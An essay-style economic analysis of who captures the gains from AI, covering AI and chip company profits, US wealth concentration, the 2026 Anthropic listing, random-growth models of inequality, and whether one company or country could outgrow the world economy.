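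Customers can also change suppliers, though it isn't clear how often they will. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, while the company must keep paying for computers it has reserved. The investment-research firm PitchBook is less worried about customers leaving. Its *Anthropic* (2026) puts the company's programming tool, Claude Code, at 54% of the enterprise coding market. PitchBook expects a lead on capability tests to lose half its value in six to twelve months, but it expects switching to stay difficult for longer because customers have built the tool into the systems they use to test and release software.

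Claude Code's position is evidence for both sides. At the end of 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft together received 69% of spending on generative AI, and Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, was too small to have its own entry in the chart Korinek and Vipra reproduce. Three years later, Anthropic has more than half of a large and profitable market. So a leader can lose its position, but the company that replaces it may also gain a large share.

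Competition authorities could step in if one company stayed ahead. In January 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into the partnerships that Microsoft, Amazon and Google had formed with OpenAI and Anthropic. That July, American, British and European authorities jointly warned about concentrated control of the things AI companies need. Barnett (2026) sees little basis for antitrust action so far, and Truth on the Market's *The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn’t* argues that nobody has shown lasting market power in the industry.

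Antitrust law would be a poor defence against a lead that grew quickly, even though these may be fair descriptions of the market today. Korinek and Vipra warn that acting after a merger is often less effective in digital markets, because the companies may already have shared their secrets. Companies can also get many of the benefits of a merger without merging. In 2024, Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI and paid the start-up $650 million for a licence.

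Narechania and Sitaraman want governments to act before a monopoly forms, for example by regulating AI companies like utilities and building a public alternative. Goldstein and Salib oppose utility-style regulation because it would require officials to set standards for a technology whose direction even experts can't predict. They also think some temporary market power is useful, since the hope of high profits encourages companies to pay for research. That argument is reasonable if the profits are temporary, but much weaker if the feedback loop in AI research allows the first company to stay ahead.

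### Who is making money in 2026

Nvidia, a chip company, is currently making most of the profit from the AI boom. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter ending 25 October 2026, including $107.6 billion from data centres. Its net income was $65.3 billion, or 56% of revenue, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). In the three months to the end of September, Anthropic had revenue of $16.95 billion, about a quarter of Nvidia's profit, and an operating loss of $567 million.

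This looks a lot like the last row of the earlier table, in which AI companies compete for scarce chips and the owner of the chips keeps most of the saving. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the quarter, or 58% of its revenue, according to the research firm Sacra. The company attributed its lower margin mainly to $5 billion of short-term computing, which costs more than computing reserved in advance. Customers wanted more AI than Anthropic could supply with its existing computers, and part of what they paid went to the owners of other computers.

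The loss makes Anthropic's business look weaker than it is. It includes about $2 billion for a programme that matches employees' donations. Without that and the cost of paying employees in shares, Anthropic had a margin of 15%, down from 19% in the previous quarter. A growing company also spends heavily on its next model before that model can be sold. Korinek and Vipra point out that many digital platforms lost money for years while competing fiercely, until a few survivors began to earn monopoly profits. We would expect low profits today whether AI was going to stay competitive permanently or was in the early stages of becoming a monopoly.

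Anthropic has promised to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure from Amazon, Google, SpaceXAI, Broadcom and other suppliers, half of it by the end of 2030. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, calculates that the company will need annual revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars to cover these commitments. If demand is lower than expected, the suppliers may still get paid while Anthropic struggles, which is another way the gains could go to the owners of computers rather than the makers of models.

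Investors expect AI companies to become very profitable, but not to take over the economy. *AI people are very, very, very, very rich* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic was worth $1.175 trillion the day after its shares began trading in November. If a mature company is worth about twenty-five times its yearly profit, that valuation corresponds to a yearly profit of $47 billion, less than Nvidia earned in its latest quarter.

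Nvidia's position may not last either. Google, AMD and Intel are trying to take business from it, and its 75% gross margin gives them a strong reason to. Goldstein and Salib note that companies further up Nvidia's supply chain also have very large market shares, including TSMC, which manufactures advanced chips, and ASML, which makes the machines for printing them. If chip designers start competing harder, some of Nvidia's profit may move to these companies instead of reaching customers.

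### How much innovators kept in the past

Nordhaus (2005) concluded in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* that innovators had captured a minuscule fraction of what American society gained from new technology. In an earlier version of the study, he put the figure at about 2.2% for 1948 to 2001.

Nordhaus wrote equations for how profits should change as productivity grows if innovators keep a given share of each cost saving. He then estimated that share from data on American businesses outside farming, rather than adding up the profits from individual inventions. He found that innovators kept around 7% of the saving at first, and that this profit faded by about 20% a year as others caught up. Their share of the total benefit is lower than 7% because society keeps benefiting after their profit has gone. For example, with a discount rate of 9%, a saving of $1 a year forever is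 worth about $11 today. A profit that starts at 7 cents a year and fades by 20% annually is worth about 24 cents, or 2.2% of the saving's value.

The estimate may not apply to AI. It is an average over half a century of mostly small improvements, few of which helped their owners make the next one. It also covers only the profits of innovators, not those of landowners or power companies that own something AI needs. On the other hand, if rivals do catch up within six months, AI profits could fade much faster than 20% a year.

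Even a small share of a very large gain could make some people extraordinarily rich. If AI doubled the world's yearly output of about $110 trillion and innovators kept 2.2% of the increase, they would earn $2.4 trillion a year, about nine times Nvidia's current profit. But that would be only about 1% of the doubled output.

Goldstein and Salib describe a future with even lower profits, in which the world economy grows by 10% a year and produces $672 trillion in 2045. Four AI companies have automated about 6% of it and have revenues of $10 trillion each, but competition cuts their margins to 1%, roughly what American grocery stores earn. Each makes a profit of $100 billion a year, and their combined profit is 0.06% of world output. At Anthropic's adjusted margin of 15%, it would be about 0.9%. Even if they kept nine tenths of their revenue, like the sole supplier in the first example, it would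 be only about 5%, because most of the economy would still be outside their business.

For AI companies to end up with most purchasing power, they would therefore have to do far more of the world's work than in this scenario and keep most of their revenue as profit for many years. To keep that much profit, they would need a lead that rivals can't close, and faster AI research is the most plausible way to get one. Without such a lead, the profits could still stay with a few firms that controlled something scarce that every AI company needed, as Nvidia does now. If many suppliers can offer good AI and enough chips and power to run it, most of the gain will go to their customers.

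## Who owns the capital, and how ownership could narrow further

The profits that AI companies keep would spread widely if most people owned similar amounts of their shares, but ownership in the United States is very unequal.

### Ownership in the United States today

Trammell and Patel put the American Gini coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for shares in listed companies. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42% owned no shares in 2022.

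*The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (Beren, 2026) reports the Federal Reserve's breakdown of wealth for the second quarter of 2026. The table shows it alongside Trammell and Patel's figures for listed shares.

| Group of households | Share of wealth, mid-2026 | Share of listed stocks, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 32.5% | 54% |
| Next 9% | 36.4% | 39% |
| Next 40% | 28.8% | 6% |
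| Bottom 50% | 2.3% | 1% |

The top 1% of US households now hold their largest share of household wealth since the Federal Reserve's series began in 1989. The bottom half held 3.5% that year and 4.1% in 1992. Their share fell below 1% after the housing crash and has only partly recovered.

A wealth Gini of 0.75 is probably too low. The group shares in the table give 0.75 if every household within a group is equally rich, and any inequality within the groups raises the figure.

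The two columns differ because poorer households keep much of their wealth in their homes. Real estate is about half the wealth of the poorest half of Americans. Trammell and Patel think a cheap house is one of the worst assets to own in an automated economy, since it plays no part in making computers, robots or energy. They don't expect the land underneath to help much either. The median American house costs as much as 400 acres of pasture in Montana, so most of its value comes from the building or from being near other people.

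Which assets earn the income from capital makes a large difference to the earlier accounting, in which the top 1% owned 35% of capital and received 34% of income at a capital share of 0.95. According to Beren, the top 1% own about 51% of all shares and mutual funds. If those were the only capital that earned anything, the top 1% would receive about 49% of national income without buying any more shares. This assumption is extreme, because land, buildings and bonds would still earn something, but it shows how far automation could concentrate income with today's owners.

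### How reliable the figures are

The Federal Reserve estimates these quarterly shares from a household survey it conducts every three years. Its *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview* explains that staff estimate the quarters between surveys, project forward from the latest one, and apply the results to national totals. The most detailed data available are from 2022, according to *The Gap Between the Rich and the Very, Very Rich* (Ensign and Lahart, 2026). The 2026 figures are therefore partly projected from data collected when the AI boom had barely begun.

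Eric Zwick, an economist at the University of Chicago, points out another limit of the Fed's data in *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The Fed assumes that every group holds the same mix of stocks, so its figures can't show whether the very richest own more of the AI companies. If they do, the Fed is understating their gains.

Economists who work from tax returns disagree more sharply. They estimate a fortune from the income it produces, so the answer depends on the return they assume. Someone who receives $1 million in interest has $50 million if the return is 2%, but $20 million if it is 5%. Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman originally assumed that everyone earned the same return on a given type of asset. Zwick and two co-authors allowed for higher returns among richer people, and estimated that the top held a smaller share of wealth.

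Researchers also disagree about what to count as wealth. The Fed includes pension rights but leaves out future Social Security benefits, which matter most to people with little else. Counting these benefits makes today's distribution look more equal. But payroll taxes fund most of them, so the benefits would be a poor substitute for capital in an economy that no longer needs workers.

Some published figures are inconsistent. Fed governor Barr says in *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (2026) that the richest tenth hold 59% of wealth. He cites the Fed's own accounts, but in those accounts the top two groups, which together make up the richest tenth, hold nearly 69%.

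### The Anthropic and SpaceX listings

Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026 at $83 each, and they closed that day at $97.17. *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A.* (Fore, 2026) reports that, at the closing price, the company's roughly 5,300 employees and seven founders held about $433 billion. It cites an analysis by the financier Steve Rattner, which found that this was more than the bottom third of Americans own.

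The stakes held by Anthropic's employees and founders add up to $441 billion at the close, which is close to Fore's figure of $433 billion. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, reports from the company's official filing that employees held about 1.8 billion stock options and 1.1 billion other share awards. An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, here $2.91 on average, so each one was worth about $94 at the close. Together, the employees' options and awards were worth $277 billion. The founders have pledged to donate 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026), so their whole stake was worth $140 billion at that price and $164 billion at the close.

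Within days the price had dropped to around $88, and Fore put the total "closer to $350 billion". The lower price alone would reduce $433 billion only to about $392 billion, and even the original $83 would give $370 billion, so the lower estimate must also be based on fewer shares.

The same problem affects valuations of the whole company. The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) values it at about $1.75 trillion at the first close, while Cameron gives $1.27 trillion. At $97.17 a share, the larger figure implies about 18 billion shares and the smaller one about 13 billion. A full count includes shares that people are entitled to but don't yet hold, such as those covered by options. The share price fell 13% from its opening level that day, but Cameron describes the valuation falling by more than a third, from a peak above $2 trillion to $1.27 trillion. Most of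 that apparent drop comes from switching between share counts. Smith's $1.175 trillion for the following day matches the smaller count, and would be about $1.6 trillion on the larger one.

The full count should include employees' options, so the right comparison is $433 billion out of $1.75 trillion. The people who built the company therefore own about a quarter of it, and outside investors own the rest.

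SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, listed in June at a valuation of $1.75 trillion and raised $75 billion. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, notes that SpaceX is now heavily invested in AI but already had a successful launch business, so less of its value reflects AI.

The comparison with the bottom third of Americans is less remarkable than it sounds, because so many households have debts larger than their assets that anyone with $100 and no debts is richer than the bottom quarter of the country combined. The $433 billion is about 0.23% of all American household wealth, which Ensign and Lahart put at nearly $186 trillion. That is still a lot for 5,300 people, most of whom joined within the last few years. At the listing price, the average employee who was not a founder had more than $44 million.

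### How a lead in wealth compounds

Rich people tend to save a larger share of their income than other people do. When nearly all income comes from capital, a person's wealth grows each year by the rate of return multiplied by the share of that return they save. Suppose everyone earns a 10% return, and the rich save 80% of it while everyone else saves 40%. Wealth then grows by 8% a year for the rich and 4% for everyone else. If automation raised the return to 50% and saving rates stayed the same, wealth would grow by 40% and 20%, and the gap would widen from 4 percentage points to 20.

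Large fortunes also tend to earn higher returns. Piketty found that the richest American university endowments earned the highest returns between 1980 and 2010, which he attributed to better managers and a wider choice of investments. Expert advice that costs $1 million a year takes 0.1% of a billion-dollar fortune but would use up a million-dollar one.

The difference between the yearly growth rates of two groups' wealth is the return gap, *g*, which includes the effect of saving as well as returns. If one group's wealth grows at rate *g*<sub>1</sub> and everyone else's at *g*<sub>2</sub>, dividing one by the other gives

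*Q*(*t*) = *Q*(0) × e<sup>*gt*</sup>, where *g* = *g*<sub>1</sub> − *g*<sub>2</sub>

*Q* is the ratio of the group's wealth to everyone else's, and *t* is the number of years. A group with 35% of wealth has a ratio of 35/65, or 0.54. It owns half of all wealth when the ratio reaches 1, and 90% when the ratio reaches 9. If the group's wealth grows 2 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, it will own half after ln(1/0.54)/0.02, or about 31 years.

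| Return gap | Years from 35% to half | Years from 35% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 31 | 141 |
| 5 points | 12 | 56 |
| 10 points | 6 | 28 |

Ownership of financial assets is already concentrated. The St. Louis Fed's *Share of Financial Assets Held by the Top 1%* (FRED, 2026) shows that the top 1% held 36.5% in the second quarter of 2026, up from 35.1% a year earlier.

The size of the gap is much harder to know. The top 1% held 30.8% of all wealth in the third quarter of 2024, according to FRED's *Share of Net Worth Held by the Top 1%* (2026). For that share to reach 32.5% by mid-2026, the group's wealth had to grow about 4.5 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's. If that gap lasted, the top 1% would hold half of all wealth in another sixteen years. But stock prices rose quickly over that period, and they can't be expected to keep doing so indefinitely.

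Data over longer periods suggest a smaller gap in wealth growth. Osmonbekov reports that the average household in the top 0.1% was 7.7 times as rich as the average household in the rest of the top 1% in mid-2026, up from 6.2 times at the end of 2019. The top 0.1%'s average wealth therefore grew 3.3 percentage points a year faster. Measured from the previous record of 6.5 times, in early 1998, the gap is only 0.6 points a year. Stock market booms widen the difference in wealth and slumps narrow it. Zwick thinks the current split looks more like the result of particular shocks than a deep change in the economy.

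Since 2019, the bottom half's wealth has grown by a larger percentage than any other group's. Ensign and Lahart attribute this to rising house prices and government relief during the pandemic. Neither gave these households much of a stake in companies.

The top 1% is about 1.4 million households, too many to count as a few people. The top 0.1%, about 137,000 households, own 15% of wealth. They would reach half in 87 years if their wealth grew 2 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, or in 17 years if it grew 10 points faster. Anthropic's founders and employees would need about 61 years at the 10-point gap to reach half. Extreme concentration in very few hands therefore requires either a large gap in growth rates or a long period without interruption.

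### Private companies and inherited fortunes

New companies often grow fastest while they are still private, when only founders, staff and selected investors can own them. Trammell and Patel report that private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% in 2025, which they attribute mainly to the growing importance of ideas and software. Outsiders can judge an unpublished technology less easily than they can count a firm's trucks, and publishing the details might destroy the technology's value. Large investors can pay experts to examine it privately, so they are willing to pay more for the shares than the public would.

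Sound Ventures, the actor Ashton Kutcher's investment firm, put $435 million into Anthropic while the company was private, when small investors had no chance to invest. Cameron values that stake at around $7 billion, a sixteenfold gain. Someone who bought at the opening price of $111.50 on the first day of trading had lost about a fifth when the price reached $88. One success doesn't tell us the average return on private investments, since funds like this also back companies that fail.

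Trammell and Patel expect companies to have even less reason to list their shares publicly if wealth becomes very concentrated. A listing is expensive, and its main benefit is access to more investors. If a few people had nearly all the money, a company could raise money from them directly.

Private ownership has one equalising effect today. When a start-up succeeds, much of the gain goes to people who were not rich before. Most of Anthropic's new multimillionaires, for example, got their shares as pay. Full automation would end this effect. If AI systems founded and ran new companies, investors would not need to offer talented young people a stake, and the gains would go to whoever owned the systems.

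Inheritance would matter much more if people no longer earned wages worth saving. Most people now build up savings from wages and spend them in retirement, and the next generation starts again with its own wages. Without such wages, a child's eventual wealth would depend almost entirely on how much wealth the parents had per child and what fraction they passed on, and a family that spent its capital could never earn it back. Trammell and Patel expect parents to respond by putting money into trusts that stop descendants from spending it quickly, which would make the surviving fortunes last longer.

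Concentration could continue even if everyone saved at the same rate and had access to the same investments, because people take different amounts of risk. Imagine a bet that doubles the stake 60% of the time and loses it 40% of the time. Someone who stakes a fifth of her wealth every round grows richer by about 2% a round in the long run, while someone who never bets has the same wealth as before. Someone who stakes two fifths slowly becomes poorer, because the losses reduce her wealth by more than the gains restore.

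A formula called the Kelly rule gives the fraction of wealth to put at risk for the best long-run growth. Trammell and Patel note that, under simplified conditions, investors who roughly follow it end up with almost all the wealth if the process continues long enough. Following the rule requires no special talent, and with excellent AI advisers it might require only patience.

### What recent models find

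The return-gap formula sets no limit below 100%, but real fortunes end. Economists describe this with random-growth models, in which fortunes compound until something resets them.

Suppose new households start with modest wealth, and existing fortunes grow *g* faster each year than that starting level. Each fortune also has a yearly chance *p* of disappearing and being replaced by a new household's. If *g* is smaller than *p*, the distribution eventually stabilizes, with the top 1% owning 0.01<sup>1 − *g*/*p*</sup> of all wealth. When *p* is 3%, the top 1% own about 5% of wealth if *g* is 1%, 22% if *g* is 2%, and 63% if *g* is 2.7%. If *g* is 3% or more, the distribution never stabilizes, and wealth keeps becoming more concentrated.

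A small change in either number can therefore greatly change the top 1%'s share. With the growth advantage at 2%, reducing the chance of losing a fortune from 3% to 2.2% would raise that share from 22% to about 66%. So trusts and the end of new fortunes could matter as much as higher returns.

Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022) used a random growth model to connect automation with inequality. Their return gap generalises Piketty's comparison between the return on capital and the growth rate, rather than measuring a difference between two groups. In their model, automation raises the return on wealth, which makes the largest fortunes larger relative to the rest.

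In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, Wossnig (2026) simulates households whose returns differ by about 5 percentage points (one standard deviation), with 92% of a household's advantage carrying over from one year to the next. Poorer households replace those that die, and workers use some of their wages to buy shares. Without redistribution, the wealth Gini settles at about 0.63, with the top 1% holding 24% of wealth and the top 10% holding 53%.

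That is less concentrated than the United States already is, so the simulated levels are a poor forecast for an automated America. This is partly because an investor's advantage in the simulation halves in about eight years, whereas the advantages of a large fortune could last as long as the fortune does. Wossnig also values shares at what companies have invested rather than at market prices, which rules out sudden gains like those at Anthropic. Still, his result shows that persistent differences in returns need not lead to one person owning everything, as long as wages and deaths keep bringing in newcomers.

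He also models a country that imports its AI, such as Britain. If foreign owners collect a constant eighth of national output as payment for AI, their share of the country's capital moves towards about 70%. If the payment rises with automation to a quarter of output or more, their share moves towards nearly 100%. The country's citizens could then be fairly equal in wealth, but they would own very little between them.

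As the earlier accounting showed, income inequality can rise without ownership becoming more concentrated. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) reach the same result in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, where they treat AI separately from physical capital. They expect AI ownership to be even more concentrated than ownership of physical capital, so inequality would rise further as income shifted to AI.

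In Growiec and colleagues' framework, physical capital such as chips and robots eventually becomes the bottleneck and receives nearly all income. Owning this hardware would then matter more than owning AI models, so the long run would be somewhat less unequal than a period in which a few AI labs earned most of the money. The framework is not a forecast. The paper's American Gini figures come from Trammell and Patel, so it is not independent evidence about how unequal ownership is.

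*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) examines whether concentrated ownership could make the whole economy poorer. In the model, households save partly because they can't insure against their skills losing value. In a pessimistic scenario, automation removes much of low-skilled people's work, makes retraining harder, makes old equipment obsolete and sends much of the extra profit outside the household sector. Total consumption and capital end up lower than without automation. Consumption, capital and output all rise in an optimistic scenario with larger productivity gains, less obsolescence and broader ownership.

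Bayraktar calls the pessimistic case a stress test, although he places the current American economy near the boundary between the two scenarios. In this case, automation goes about halfway on the model's scale, which cuts paid low-skilled work by around 80% but raises general productivity by only 9%. Equipment also wears out or becomes obsolete at over 18% a year instead of 6%. Because several conditions change at once, comparing the two scenarios does not isolate the effect of ownership. All households also earn the same return on their savings, so the model can't show whether large fortunes would grow faster than small ones.

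### What could keep ownership broad

Pension funds already spread ownership more widely than the figures for shares suggest. In a defined-contribution plan, such as an American 401(k), the saver owns investments and gets whatever they earn. According to FRED's *Share of Defined Contribution Pension Entitlements Held by the 99th to 99.9th* (2026) and its matching series for the top 0.1%, the top 1% hold about 12% of the money in these plans. The top 1% own 51% of the shares and funds that households own directly. If we added the money in these plans and assumed it was all in shares, they would own about 43% of the total.

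Traditional pensions are spread even more equally. In FRED's data, the top 0.1% hold 1.6% of them, and the rest of the top 1% hold 5%. But a traditional pension promises a set income, so a retired teacher wouldn't automatically receive more if her pension fund's AI shares rose tenfold. Her employer could put less into the fund instead.

Index funds let small savers earn the same return on listed companies as a billionaire, apart from a small fee. This removes part of the gap between the returns that rich and small investors earn, but it doesn't undo existing inequality. If everyone owned the same fund and reinvested the same fraction of the returns, each person's share of the total would stay the same, and people with no savings would still have none.

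The 2026 listings opened two of the most valuable AI companies to these funds and to ordinary investors, but Anthropic sold shares worth only about 5% of the company at the listing price, and SpaceX about 4%. Existing owners can sell more later, though buyers will have to pay the price at that time. Listing therefore narrows the gap in future returns, but early investors keep the gains they have already made. Trammell and Patel also think AI could help small savers by making private companies easier to value and small sums cheaper to pool.

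AI companies need so much money that their founders have to give up most of the ownership. Anthropic's seven founders together own about 9% of the company after five years. Selling new shares dilutes a founder's stake but doesn't necessarily make her poorer. If she owns half of a company worth $1 billion and it sells $1 billion of new shares, she then owns a quarter of a company worth $2 billion, which is still $500 million. The new shares go to investors with money to spare, so dilution spreads ownership of one company more than it spreads wealth.

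Heirs who spend too much have historically been one of the main limits on family fortunes. In an automated economy, they would still ruin their own families, but their spending would make other wealthy families richer. When an heir builds a palace today, much of the cost becomes wages for builders and gardeners. If robots did the work, that money would go to the robots' owners.

Large families could also divide fortunes among more heirs. If rich couples had three children each while everyone else had two, and generations were thirty years apart, this would offset the effect of earning about 1.4 percentage points more a year on wealth per person, but the rich as a group would still own just as much.

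Philanthropy could take some fortunes out of family control, such as those the Anthropic founders have pledged to give away, but the trustees of the recipient charities would then decide how to use the money. Charities can also accumulate wealth. American foundations must generally spend at least 5% of their assets each year, which limits their growth when investments earn 7% but would barely slow it if automation raised returns to 50%.

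## How one company or country could come to own most of the world economy

A single company or country can come to produce more than the rest of the world combined if its output grows faster for long enough. We can estimate how long this would take by applying the return-gap formula to output instead of wealth. A company with 1% of world output would reach half in about 46 years if it grew 10 percentage points a year faster than the rest of the world, or in about 9 years if it grew 50 points faster. A country with a quarter of world output, like the United States, would need about 11 years with a 10-point gap and just over 2 years with a 50-point gap.

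No company yet accounts for 1% of the world economy. Walmart has the largest revenue, $680 billion a year, which 80,000 Hours puts at about 0.6% of world output. Even that overstates Walmart's share, because much of the revenue goes to the suppliers of the goods it sells.

Nvidia's sales can't outgrow the rest of the economy for long, because its customers pay for chips with money they earn there. Its revenue roughly doubled over the past year, and if it kept doubling, it would equal half of world output in about seven years. To outproduce everyone else, a company would have to do most of the world's production itself instead of selling chips to other producers.

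### Why a lead might widen

Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought thinks a country could come to own most of the world economy without conquering anyone. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), he notes that economies have grown roughly exponentially. If two countries grow at the same steady rate, the ratio between their outputs stays the same. After full automation, however, a country could spend its output on robots and computers that do the work of more people. Growth might then keep getting faster as the economy got larger, so a country with a lead could pull further ahead. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth very much.

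In the equation behind his charts, a country's growth rate is proportional to its output:

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*<sub>0</sub> / (1 − *kY*<sub>0</sub>*t*)

*Y*<sub>0</sub> is the country's output at the start, *t* is the number of years, and *k* is a constant. Suppose the leader starts with 50% more output than a follower and at first grows by 3% a year, so the follower at first grows by 2%. After 30 years, the leader's output has risen tenfold and the follower's two and a half times, so the leader produces six times as much as the follower.

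This equation gives the leader infinite output after 33 years, so it can only describe a limited period. Davidson makes the same point more simply in a note to the Forethought essay. At 3% growth, a country with 50% more output is about 14 years ahead. If both countries follow the same path, the leader stays 14 years ahead, but the ratio between their outputs grows as growth speeds up. Once output doubles every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, and the leader produces 128 times as much as the follower.

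Doubling every two years means growing about 41% a year. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a White House paper, cites an estimate of 45% annual growth if AI can do every human task. The estimates it lists for AI that replaces only some work are far lower, between about 1% and 45% more output in total, mostly over ten years.

Fast growth also has to last. If it stopped after one doubling, the leader would never be more than three times as large as the follower. Even a 128-fold lead would be temporary if both countries reached the same technological limits, since the follower would get there 14 years later. To make its lead permanent, the leader would have to use those years to take something the follower could not get afterwards.

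### Why the leader needs more than half

Countries that trade with each other grow more like one large economy than like several small ones. If the United States, with 25% of world output, tried to grow without trading with other countries, the countries producing the other 75% could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or alliance needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world.

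The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output. If American output rose eightfold while everyone else's stayed the same, the United States alone would produce about 73%. China, which now produces about 20%, would reach two thirds if only its output rose eightfold. Davidson takes the eightfold figure from Britain, whose share of world output rose that much during the Industrial Revolution. The comparison is weak, because a share can rise eightfold only if it starts below an eighth. Britain also grew by trading with a world many times its size, and a country that already produces a quarter of world output has less room to grow that way.

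The leader would also need to manage without the other economies, or at least be able to threaten to. Davidson imagines a sudden end to trade that cuts output everywhere to a third of its previous level. The leader's share of world output would stay the same, and if its output doubled every year, it would recover in about 19 months. Because the leader could manage without trade, it could demand very favourable terms for continuing it.

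The losses would probably be unequal, though. An isolated United States would struggle to replace the chip-printing machines its faster growth depended on, because ASML, which makes them, is Dutch. Davidson thinks a gradual separation is more plausible than a sudden one.

An alliance also might not form or last. If 51 of 100 equally rich people can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25. Members who foresee this may refuse to join. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold an alliance together, and that a national government could stop part of its own economy from breaking away.

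### How technology reaches everyone else

Davidson is least certain about how quickly other countries would copy the leader. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for much of the twentieth century because they could adopt technology others had already developed. In the earlier example, if copying cut the follower's delay from 14 years to two, the leader would be twice as large as the follower instead of 128 times as large.

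Ordinary trade would spread technology too. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so American AI companies could earn a lot by selling their services abroad. Davidson gives the example of American AI systems showing German workers how to build robots in German factories. Those robots could then build more robots in Germany. If several AI companies competed for the contract, the German factory owners might keep most of the gains.

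A sale like this helps both companies, but other countries also learn from it how to make the product. Neither company has a reason to count that against the deal. A government that wanted its country to outgrow the rest of the world would therefore have to ban many profitable sales, which would make the country poorer in the short run. Davidson thinks this would take a large, coordinated effort. He thinks it is most likely if the United States and its allies extended their export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries.

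A commenter on the forum LessWrong, replying to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, argues that leaks would become much rarer once AI systems did the research, because no human would know the secrets. The commenter thinks even a small nation could then outgrow the world if it had a long enough head start and nobody attacked or blockaded it. This secrecy would protect research methods better than products, since anyone who bought a robot could still take it apart.

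Ownership could become concentrated even if production did not. If American investors bought German factories, the output would still count as German, but the profits would go to the United States. Davidson leaves open whether American companies could buy most of the world's capital this way. Wossnig simulates a country that imports its AI, and foreigners end up owning about 70% or more of the capital. This suggests that American companies could buy most of the world's capital if the payments for AI were large and the owners kept reinvesting them.

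### Could one company do it?

Davidson thinks a company is less likely than a country to outgrow the rest of the world, but finds it surprisingly plausible. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, which would give it nearly all of the world's capacity for mental work. Before a rival caught up, it would then have to acquire more physical capital than the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion.

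Suppose the company gets $1 trillion of equipment and has nine months left. If the equipment could build a copy of itself every month, nine doublings would turn it into $512 trillion. Davidson originally expected capital to double about once a year after the arrival of AGI. At that pace, the company would need almost nine years. He later said a faster pace was more plausible, because AI would already have greatly improved itself by then.

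Such a company might be able to afford more than $1 trillion of equipment. The world spends about $50 trillion a year on human labour, and 80,000 Hours suggests that people could eventually spend a similar share of world output on AI that does the same work. Starting with $10 trillion of equipment instead of $1 trillion would save the company a little over three doublings. But the company might not own all the equipment it pays for. Much of the $895 billion that Anthropic has committed to computing and infrastructure, for example, will pay for using other companies' computers.

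Taxes could slow the process considerably. If a company reinvested all its profits and grew by 60% a year while the rest of the world grew by 10%, it would go from 1% of world output to half in 9 years. A 50% tax on its profits would cut its growth to 30% and the gap from 50 points to 20, so it would take 23 years instead. A government could also block the company's purchases, regulate its prices or nationalise it. Davidson expects governments to have strong reasons to intervene, because a company with that much industry could also build weapons. The company might try to seize power by force, but that is a separate route that doesn't depend on growing faster than the rest of the world.

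The higher the return on capital, the less time a government has to act before capital moves to a country with lower taxes. Trammell and Patel describe an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries who puts all new investment in the one with lower taxes. That country would have twice as much of the capital as the other after around a decade at a 5% return, but within a year at a 100% return. They warn that a country which attracted capital this way might outgrow the others and become too powerful for them to punish.

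### Land, minerals and energy

A company or country that owned every machine in the world would still have to buy raw materials from others. *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size* (Eden and Kuruc, 2024) found that natural resources (fuels, minerals, timber, cropland and pasture) earn less than 5% of world income. That share has shown no trend over the past half century, even though the world's population doubled.

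If that share stayed the same under full automation, the owner of all the machines could receive about 95% of world income. If resources became scarce enough to earn more than half of world income, the machine owner would have to own many of them too in order to receive most of it. Eden and Kuruc expect the resource share to remain small partly because they expect the population to stay close to its historical range. That reasoning doesn't apply to robot factories that double every year and soon use far more land and energy than people ever did.

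Resource owners can also have more bargaining power than their share of income suggests. The Council of Economic Advisers cites an estimate that by 2030 data centres could need more than 10% of today's world supply of gallium, a metal used in chips. A country that refused to sell its gallium could delay production worth far more than the metal.

### Why poorer countries could stop catching up

Over the past 75 years or so, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. Trammell and Patel explain that poor countries had many workers with little equipment, so importing machines and know-how made those workers much more productive. Once machines can run without workers, a large workforce is no longer a reason to invest, and income per person depends mostly on capital per person. A country with a twentieth as much capital per person as a rich country would have roughly a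 twentieth of the income per person, and that ratio would persist if both grew at the same rate.

Some countries could become poorer in absolute terms. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, model a country that owns no capital and lives by exporting labour-intensive goods, such as textiles. World output is

*Y* = *K*<sup>*α*</sup>*L*<sup>1−*α*</sup>

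An invention that lets capital do more of the work raises *α*, capital's share of income. Producers adopt it if capital per worker is above a threshold, defined here as one unit. With two units per worker, raising *α* from a third to a half increases output by 12% but cuts wages by 16%. The exporting country's income also falls by 16%, since it has only labour to sell. With ten units per worker, the same invention raises wages by 10%, because output grows enough to outweigh labour's smaller share.

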